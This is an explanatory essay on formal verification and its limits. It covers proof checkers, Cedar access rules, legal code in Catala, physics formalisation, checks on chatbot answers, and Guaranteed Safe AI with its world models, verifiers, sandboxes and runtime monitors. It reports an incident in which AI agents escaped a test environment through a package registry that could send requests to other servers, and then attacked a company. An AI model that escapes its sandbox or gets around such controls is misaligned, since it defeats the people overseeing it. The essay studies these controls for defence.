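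Even the timing of an answer can carry information. In Christiano's scheme, the filter accepts a proof only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten, so the system can't send a signal by answering early or late.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer that computation endangers people only when it leads to harmful actions in the world. They would therefore put proof checks on the hardware and devices through which a system acts. This would extend checking from answers to actions, but it requires formal models of physical equipment. It also protects only the routes that have a check, so a check on a laboratory machine would not stop a harmful email.

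A more practical safeguard is to run the system on an isolated machine, limit its computing time, and log what it does. The checker needs isolation too, since compiling an untrusted Lean file can run code its author put there. These measures are ways to supervise the process. They work whether or not the output comes with a proof, and they are still needed when it does.

### What output checking can replace

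Someone who uses only checked answers doesn't need to investigate who wrote them or how trustworthy the author is. A company can switch to a new model without first studying its reliability, because any wrong proofs will fail the same check. People still have to review the specification.

A checked answer gives no grounds for trusting the system's other answers. Suppose one model proves theorems correctly on the first attempt, and another submits a hundred attempts for each one that passes. A user who sees only accepted proofs will see a perfect record from both. If the user then asks each model for medical advice that nobody can formalise, neither record is a reason to believe the answer. A log of failed attempts would at least show how the models differ at proving theorems.

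How much supervision the check can replace also depends on what happens when an answer is missing. If a supplier fails to prove that a packet filter is safe, little is lost, because the host can reject the filter or run it with the slower checks. A missing answer matters more when people rely on a model to find problems. An engineer can confirm a reported bug by running the program on the input that triggers it, but has nothing to run if the model reports no bugs. The engineer can ask for a proof that the program meets its specification, but without one, the decision whether to use the program depends on how thoroughly the model searched.

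## Formal checking in law, science and policy rules

Mathematicians and programmers can hand a question to a proof checker because they already have exact ways to state it. In most other fields someone has to create them. A question is ready for a checker when it meets four conditions:

1. Its terms have exact definitions.
2. The people concerned agree on the premises.
3. Someone can write the claim in those terms.
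4. Someone can enter the facts of the case without dispute.

A missing definition is usually obvious, because nobody can write the formal statement without it. Disputed premises and facts are easier to overlook, because the checker accepts whatever the author enters.

### Access rules

Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. A hospital might write two rules:

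```cedar
permit (principal in Group::"nurses",
        action == Action::"viewRecord", resource)
when { resource.ward == principal.ward };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.sealed };
```

The first rule lets nurses view the records of patients on their own ward, and the second blocks all access to sealed records. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

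This case comes close to meeting all four conditions. The terms are fields in a database, the hospital sets the premises, and the claim is only that a particular request is allowed. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved general facts about it, such as that no request matching a `forbid` rule succeeds. A separate Rust program makes the real decisions, in under a millisecond according to Koomullil. Amazon tests that program against the Lean model on random inputs.

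The hospital still has to trust that the two programs agree, that the rules match what it intended and that its staff records are current. If a nurse changed wards last week and nobody updated the database, Cedar will apply the rule correctly and let the nurse see the wrong patients' records.

Developers have begun to control AI agents with rules of this kind. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a Lean program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, such as refunding an order, the program ties the proposal to trusted evidence, rather than to the agent's own account of the order, and then checks it against the policy.

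Models can also draft the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports a system that translated a medical policy of 88 rules into Cedar. The translation covered more of the rules than a set of hand-written safeguards, which covered 23. Cedar's tools caught syntax errors, conflicting rules and rules with no effect, but they can't check whether a rule matches the sentence it came from. The policy was artificial, since GPT-5.2 had drafted it for the test.

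### Derivations in physics and engineering

A theoretical physics paper normally states its starting assumptions, and the rest is mathematics. Joseph Tooby-Smith began putting such results into Lean with *HepLean* (2024), a project that later became PhysLean and is now Physlib. Its contributors likewise choose a starting point and derive what follows, rather than trying to reduce physics to a few axioms.

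The two Higgs doublet model adds a second set of Higgs fields to the standard theory of particle physics. Its potential gives the energy of these fields, and it is stable if the energy has a lower limit. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis et al., 2006), a widely cited paper, gave a condition for stability. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) showed that the condition is too weak.

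Let K be the overall size of the fields, which is zero or more, and let k be a list of three numbers (k₁, k₂, k₃) that describes their arrangement. The potential is

```
V = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k)
```

The 2006 condition looks at each arrangement separately. It requires J₄ to be positive, or to be zero with J₂ not negative. V then has a lowest value for every k, but these lowest values may have no common limit. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². For k = (cos t, −sin t, 0), choosing the best K gives

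```
lowest V = −sin²t / (4 × (1 − cos t)²) ≈ −1/t²   for small t
```

This is about −100 when t is 0.1 and about −10,000 when t is 0.01. The potential meets the condition and is unstable.

Tooby-Smith had picked this paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalise. He believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalisation. It affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, so he doesn't expect much damage to later work. The kernel has checked the counterexample, but readers have to trust that the Lean definitions match the physicists' model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a second Higgs doublet exists.

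A similar gap turned up in engineering. System identification is the practice of building mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, formalised a lemma from Lennart Ljung's standard textbook about recovering random noise e from the disturbance v that it causes. In a simple case, v is the current noise minus half the previous noise, and the lemma gives a formula for working backwards:

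```
v(t) = e(t) − ½ e(t−1)
e(t) = v(t) + ½ v(t−1) + ¼ v(t−2) + …
```

The textbook's proof changes the order of an infinite double sum, a step Lean would not accept without a justification. If e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, the noise doubles with each step into the past, v is always zero, and the formula returns zero instead of e. Mejari and colleagues proved that the formula works with probability one for ordinary random noise, though not for every sequence. They wrote the Lean code with Claude's help and reviewed the statements themselves.

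The same division applies in chemistry. A checker can confirm that if a substance reacts at a rate proportional to its concentration, the concentration falls exponentially, but a chemist has to find out whether a given reaction behaves that way.

### Tax and benefit law

People often dispute what legal terms mean. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates written requirements into formulas about sequences of events, found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle in driving law. A rule about keeping a safe distance can't become a formula until someone defines "safe distance".

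Tax and benefit rules are more suitable because much of their text describes a calculation. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language for these rules. Its main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell a home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for two of the previous five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exclusion if the seller used it for a different sale in the past two years.

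In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an existing conclusion, but in a statute it often does, because the general rule comes first and its exceptions later. Catala handles exceptions with default logic, in which a rule applies unless an exception does. Programmers can therefore keep the law's order and put each piece of code beside the paragraph it translates, where a lawyer can compare the two.

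Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F\* to prove that the core steps of Catala's compiler preserve a program's meaning. People still have to trust that the rest of the compiler is correct, that the code matches the statute, and that the facts entered into the program, such as the periods when a home was someone's principal residence, are true.

The team also translated the 27 articles of law that define French family benefits into about 1,500 lines of code and legal text. Their results agreed with the government's online simulator on the cases they tried, but when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it had missed an exception for one-child families in overseas territories. They caught the error by comparing the simulator's translation of the law with their own, not through a proof.

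### A benefit claim with one judged fact

Suppose a benefit pays €40 a week for a child under 16 who lives with the applicant, provided that the applicant's income is at most €30,000. In Lean, the rule could be:

```lean
structure Case where
  age       : Nat
  income    : Nat
  livesWith : Bool

def weekly (c : Case) : Nat :=
  if c.age < 16 ∧ c.income ≤ 30000 ∧ c.livesWith then 40 else 0
```

The applicant is a father who earns €24,000. His nine-year-old daughter sleeps at his home three nights a week and for most of the school holidays, and at her mother's home the rest of the time. A caseworker has to decide whether she lives with him. Lean accepts a proof for either answer:

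```lean
theorem award   : weekly ⟨9, 24000, true⟩  = 40 := by decide
theorem refusal : weekly ⟨9, 24000, false⟩ = 0  := by decide
```

Both theorems are true, because each is about the facts written in its brackets, but neither is evidence about where the girl lives. If caseworkers are right about that nine times out of ten, attaching a proof to each decision won't make them right more often.

The formal rule is still useful, because it shows when the question matters. For a 17-year-old, the payment is zero whatever the caseworker thinks:

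```lean
theorem too_old (i : Nat) (l : Bool) : weekly ⟨17, i, l⟩ = 0 := by
  simp [weekly]
```

The office could also replace the judgement with a number, such as at least 183 nights a year. It would then only have to count nights, although the parents might dispute the count too. But this changes the law. A father whose daughter stays 182 nights would get nothing, even if everyone who knows the family would say she lives with him.

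### Company policies and chatbot answers

In the benefit example, a person entered the facts. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, use language models both to enter the facts and to translate the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the service, which companies can use to check what their chatbots tell customers.

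A model first turns the company's written policy into a set of logical rules, M, which staff can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. If their translations agree, an SMT solver compares them with the rules, and the main verdicts are:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | C follows from M and P |
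| Invalid | C contradicts M and P |
| Satisfiable | C may be true or false, depending on facts not given |

One of their examples is a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. The obvious calculation supports that answer, since $37.50 less 40 per cent is $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and the tax brings it to $35.75.

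But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars for up to half the price, if they accept a discount of only 25 per cent. The price before tax is then $38.13. Fifteen credits cost $9, the remaining $23.13 is paid in cash, and with tax the total comes to $35.34. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

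Amazon's researchers tested ARc on 563 question-answer pairs, running each three times. They made most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, so the errors may differ from those real chatbots make. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

| Checker | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Share of approved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
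| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Three model judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |

An and colleagues report 99.4 per cent "soundness" for ARc, meaning that it wrongly approved an answer in only 10 of 1,689 decisions. This is much weaker than the soundness of a proof checker, and a system that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. About one in 18 of the answers ARc approved was wrong, and it approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers. With a single translation, its approvals were no more reliable than those of the model judges. Most of its extra caution came from requiring the translations to agree.

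In a small test on an airline's refund rules, several hours of correcting the policy by hand reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18 and raised right ones from 11 to 20 out of 44. The people making the corrections could see about two-thirds of the test questions, so the result may be too favourable. They also found a question that no solver could settle, because the airline says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't say whether this includes people who took the flight anyway.

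### Patent analysis

Patents are even harder to check formally. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, and under US law a product infringes only if it has every one, literally or in an equivalent form. Lawyers can argue for years about what a feature's description means and whether a product has it.

Koomullil's machine-learning model scores the match for each feature separately, from 0 to 1. Features can depend on one another, and a feature counts as zero if one it depends on scores below 0.65. Lean then certifies a weighted average, the coverage. Koomullil works through three features of a memory module:

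| Feature | Depends on | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed circuit board | – | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Memory devices mounted on the board | The board | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Devices organised into a number of ranks | The devices | 2.0 | 0.82 |

The coverage is

```
(0.3 × 0.90 + 1.0 × 0.87 + 2.0 × 0.82) / 3.3 ≈ 84.2%
```

If the model had given the memory devices a score of 0.65 instead of 0.87, the coverage would be 77.6 per cent. At 0.64, the devices would fall below the threshold, the ranks would count as zero, and the coverage would be 27.6 per cent. Lean would certify either figure, although the scores differ by only 0.01 and no court has said how such a score should be set.

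The premises can also be disputed. Infringement requires every feature, so a high average doesn't establish it, and the weights are Koomullil's own choice. Lean has checked the coverage calculation and some basic properties of the system. For the other planned uses, such as deciding whether a company is free to sell a product, most of the correctness arguments are informal sketches. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, tested the system on an invented case with no court decision to compare it with, so there is no measure of how often its conclusions are right.

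### Narrower judgement or unearned authority

Supporters of these partial certificates argue that they leave people less to judge. Koomullil compares his system to a verified calculator, whose user is responsible only for the numbers entered. Language models make mistakes in the part of the work that a solver can take over. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading models and 5 specialised ones on applying written safety policies and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another.

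Separating the judgement of facts from the application of rules can improve results. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji and Wang (2026) had a model estimate whether each relevant fact was true of a conversation, then had a logic program apply the rules. This system let through 0.5 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 6.0 per cent when a model judged everything and 22.0 per cent with no safeguard. Another language model scored the results, and Chatterji and Wang describe a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

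Translation into logic can also show people where they need to make a judgement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had models formalise the same medical-device requirements several times. Where the versions disagreed, the original wording was often ambiguous.

Critics reply that a proof can make the part that depends on human judgment look more certain than it is. The legal research project COHUBICOL points out that people who write law as code usually have no authority to interpret it, yet others may treat their version as official. Courts can also change the law's meaning later. Catala's own introductory book urges caution about automating anything beyond tax and social benefits.

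A trial by Merigoux and colleagues with 18 law students partly supports this worry. After a short introduction and a question session, seven said they could certify that the Catala code for Section 121 did exactly what the law says. The researchers had reversed one comparison, writing ≥ for ≤, and only two of the seven noticed. Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging for people with no programming experience, but the other five were ready to certify a wrong translation. The students were French and were reading American tax law, and the trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the formal code made them more confident than ordinary text would have.

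Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by showing two groups the same doubtful judgement, one with a certificate and one without, and seeing which group questions it more. Neither the Catala trial nor Amazon's evaluation did this. The evidence for narrower judgement is therefore better than the evidence for the critics' claim, though it mostly comes from the systems' developers and concerns how well the systems perform, not how people read their verdicts.

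The way the certificate presents its inputs probably matters. Tooby-Smith labels every definition in his paper as an input or a derived result, so a physicist can see what to question. The benefits office could do the same for the father. Its letter could replace "Refused, formally verified" with a statement that he would receive €40 a week if his daughter lived with him, but that the caseworker decided she doesn't, along with instructions for appealing against that decision.

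## Formal proof about the physical world and about AI behaviour

The most ambitious use of formal proof is to show that an AI system, or each action it takes, is safe. Such a proof might concern a car, a power grid or a laboratory, so its premises have to describe these things correctly.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out one approach in the 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their AI system doesn't act on the world directly. It proposes an output, and three components decide whether the output goes through:

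- The world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the output.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof certificate that others can audit.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by one of the paper's co-authors, explains that guarantees can vary in strength. A proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate of the risk would become correct with enough computing time.

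The world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that the possibilities it allows include whatever actually happens. For example, a model that allows only temperatures below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature stays in that range, even though the model doesn't predict the exact value.

### A braking controller

Suppose an AI system is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle. Ten times a second, a small separate program either lets the AI carry on or applies the brakes fully. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle while moving.

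In the world model, v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the obstacle. Full braking reduces the speed by at least b = 6 metres per second every second. When the program isn't braking, the AI can increase the speed by at most A = 3 metres per second every second. The time between checks is T = 0.1 seconds.

A car that brakes at rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The spare distance is therefore

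```
margin = d − v² / (2b)
```

The program lets the AI carry on only if the margin would still be zero or more after another tenth of a second of full acceleration:

```
d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2b)
```

At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, this requires about 36.4 metres. The proof uses an invariant, like the proof of the binary search, and has three steps:

1. The margin is zero or more at the start, which is an assumption about where the car begins.
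2. It stays that way. While the AI drives, the program's check guarantees this until the next check. If the car is braking at an actual rate a, the margin changes at the rate v(a/b − 1), which can't be negative because a is at least b.
3. A collision is therefore impossible. If d reaches zero and the margin isn't negative, v must also be zero.

These steps cover every journey that fits the model, whatever the AI tries to do between checks. The response to critics describes a similar design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which engineers prove that a simple backup controller can always recover from what the advanced one does, without having to prove that the advanced controller is safe by itself.

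Sensor errors can go into the model too. Suppose the distance reading is at most 1 metre too high and the speed reading at most 0.5 metres per second too low. The program can allow for the worst case, and at a reading of 20 metres per second it then needs a distance reading of about 39.1 metres. The guarantee depends on all of these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Full braking slows the car by at least 6 m/s every second | Ice, worn tyres or a steep descent |
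| The sensors stay within their error limits | Fog or dirt on a sensor |
| The program runs on time and the brakes respond at once | An overloaded computer or slow brakes |
| The car detects the obstacle, and the obstacle doesn't move | A dark object at night or a reversing lorry |

On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. If the car is travelling at 72 km/h when it starts braking 39 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 65 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this road.

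The response to critics recommends a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model and switches to more cautious behaviour when they disagree. A monitor could detect ice from wheel slip during ordinary driving and slow the car in advance. If the first sign of ice is weak emergency braking, the warning comes too late.

### Proofs about neural networks

The braking proof treats the AI as a black box. Proving something about a neural network itself is much harder. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. A tiny network with two such neurons is

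```
y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)
```

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Bounding each neuron separately shows only that y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. Splitting the range of x into two cases proves the tighter bound. When x is at most 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so y = x. When x is above 1, both neurons are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations by bounding many at once, but rough bounds may fail to prove a true property.

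In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex solver to check properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. One property was that the network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Later tools have verified properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove that no change below a certain size can alter the label the network gives to one particular image. This doesn't establish that the label is right, or that the network will recognise every pedestrian.

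In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. He adds that proofs often treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. He gives no measurements, but the gap in size between verified networks and language models supports his conclusion. Verification is also limited because nobody has a formula for properties such as "never misleads the user".

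Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the whole network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests extracting some of what a model has learned and turning it into formally verified code. It notes that a physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one they use to recognise their mother. The method would therefore work for only some of a model's abilities.

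Another possibility is to train a neural network to find the function that a safety proof relies on. In the braking example, this function is the margin, which acts as a certificate because a few facts about it imply that the car is safe. A power grid is too complicated for someone to find such a function by hand, but a neural network could learn one, and a smaller trusted program could check it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* lists these neural certificates among the aims of a British research programme.

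### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a UK government research agency, runs the £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

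In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine-learning systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the cancelled work to an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification.

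ARIA also dropped its next planned funding call for applications to physical systems, though existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In her thesis for the programme, published in May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects to test whether AI can make verified defences practical on a larger scale. A further call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified security software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

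This work has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme that used verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

A verified firewall would help protect a power grid, but it wouldn't prove that an AI controlling the grid keeps it stable. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not to a failure of physical modelling. The harder claim about physical systems therefore remains largely untested.

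### Objections to the approach, and the replies

Andrew Dickson, quoted in the response to critics, argues that the guarantees can only concern simplified and uncertain models of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed but had no proof that it would land safely.

The response is that although every guarantee is relative to a model, a sound overapproximation is enough. A model can also leave out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. This shows that simple models can be useful, but the simulation had no certified limit on its error, so it doesn't show that anyone can establish that such models are sound. Establishing soundness requires knowing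 that nothing outside the model's range will happen. *The Singapore Consensus* also describes sound abstractions of physical laws as hard to construct.

Dickson's second objection is that a guarantee would require detailed, complete data about the world's initial state. According to the response, this is true only for exact predictions. The braking program, for example, works with a distance reading that may be wrong by a metre. But this reply is weaker where small errors grow quickly. An error of one millimetre that doubles every hour reaches about 17 kilometres after a day, and a model that allows for all of it would rule out almost nothing. The response itself recommends the approach for well-understood subjects that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour.

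Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, puts this in terms of information. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful and I the specification. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification removes. Young's claim is that

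```
I(O; I) < H(O)
```

so no specification captures harm completely. By definition, the two quantities differ by the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The inequality therefore restates the assumption that harm is too ambiguous for a specification to settle. That assumption is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

The response to critics argues that a safety specification can forbid more than it needs to. A rule that a robot must never move faster than walking pace near people would prevent many injuries without defining injury. Young reaches a similar recommendation from a different argument. He proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that, like a circuit breaker, would work regardless of the software's commands.

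DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that would make only sequences proved safe. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would mean simulating an entire human body, and Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The response offers a narrower test. A model would check whether each protein in a virus could help the virus enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus could not infect people.

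This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and the response concedes that current methods can't carry it out. The test would miss other harms, such as a virus that infects wheat. The narrower property is easier to define, but people would still have to decide which other harms need a test.

Hatfield-Dodds's broadest objection is that the approach hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". People still have to establish that the world model is accurate, and he would rather they worked directly on what could go wrong. According to the response, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are written down for others to inspect.

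An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when such an assumption is wrong. OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment allowed limited internet access through a package registry, a service for downloading software. According to Kang and Kim, its designers had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof based on the designers' model would not have prevented the escape.

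Hatfield-Dodds is right that the work moves to other questions, but this helps if those questions are easier. For the car, engineers can measure brakes and sensors instead of predicting everything a neural network might do. For a chatbot, a world model would have to cover how people respond to anything it might write. The response agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for electricity grids and supply chains.

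Dickson also doubts that AI will help enough before it becomes dangerous. He expects it to help with proofs, but sees modelling and specification as the greatest challenges. AI provers have improved greatly since he wrote, which supports his expectation about proofs. According to the response, AI assistants will also help people write and test models, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Every possible run and one finite certificate

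Kang and Kim compare the attack on Hugging Face in July with OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts in October. In both cases an AI system proposed candidates and a program tested them, but the cases differ in what people wanted to establish. A successful candidate was an exploit in the first case and a proof in the second.

Let R(a, w) be a check that a computer can always finish. In mathematics, it might be whether w is a proof of statement a. In security, w is an input and a number of steps, and the check is whether program a breaks its safety rule when it runs on that input for that many steps. Logicians distinguish two forms of claim:

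```
Σ₁:  there is a w for which R(a, w) holds
Π₁:  for every w, R(a, w) fails
```

A single example establishes a Σ₁ claim, such as "this theorem has a proof" or "this program has an exploit". "This program is safe" is a Π₁ claim because it covers every possible run, so passing tests cannot establish it unless they are known to cover every case.

A better AI system can't remove this difference. Suppose a system tries a limited number of attacks on any program it is given, and answers "safe" if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove that it will call infinitely many unsafe programs safe. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, someone could add a list of them to the system, and it would then judge every program correctly. The corrected system could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

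This result doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The braking proof is finite but covers infinitely many runs, because it uses an invariant that holds in all of them.

If a consistent theory proves that a program is safe, the program is safe in the model. Otherwise some run would break the safety rule, and the theory could prove this step by step. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so it would be inconsistent.

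The reverse doesn't hold, because some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. Let T be any consistent theory with a fixed list of axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems, and consider this program:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, …
    if n encodes a proof of a contradiction in T
        open the sandbox
```

The program opens the sandbox if and only if the theory T is inconsistent. T is consistent, so the program never opens it. But T cannot prove this, because the proof would also establish T's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger theory could prove it, as with the program that Aaronson and Yedidia constructed.

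### Which limits engineers can design around

Faster computers and better models won't remove the limits set by undecidability and incompleteness. But these limits concern arbitrary programs, and an engineer can choose which program to build. The strange program above becomes provably safe if someone deletes its last line. Kang and Kim conclude that developers should design systems containing AI agents so that a safety proof exists before deployment, instead of looking for one afterwards. Developers who do this may have to reject some safe programs.

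The size of a system is mostly a practical limit on verification. A real computer has finitely many states, but far too many to check one by one. Young also reports a proof that a simplified form of checking whether a system has understood its own rules is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Solvers still handle many large problems of this kind, and engineers can make the problems easier by keeping the verified part of a system small, as in the braking program.

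| Limit | Kind | What design can do |
|---|---|---|
| No method can judge every program | Principle | Build programs that come with a proof |
| Some safe programs have no proof in a given theory | Principle | Use a different program for the same job |
| A theory can't prove its own consistency | Principle | Rely on a theory that mathematicians have studied for a long time |
| The system has too many states or neurons | Practice | Put a small verified program between the system and its actions |
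| Harm is hard to define | Partly principle, if Young is right | Forbid a wider range of outcomes |
| The model may not match the world | Outside what a proof can settle | Measure, monitor and leave larger margins |

A sandbox is one way to put a small program between the AI and the outside world. Engineers then have to show that every route out passes through a guard, rather than that the AI itself is safe. They can check this if they can list all the routes, but they also have to make sure that the list matches the machines they run. If attackers find a route that isn't on the list, the proof gives no protection against it.

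Designers can make safer assumptions about the physical world, but doing so usually reduces performance. The braking controller could assume that every road is icy and that the brakes slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. With perfect sensors, it would then need about 35 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. That is roughly the distance it needed at 72 km/h on a good road. The guarantee would now also cover ice, but drivers would have to travel at less than half the speed everywhere.
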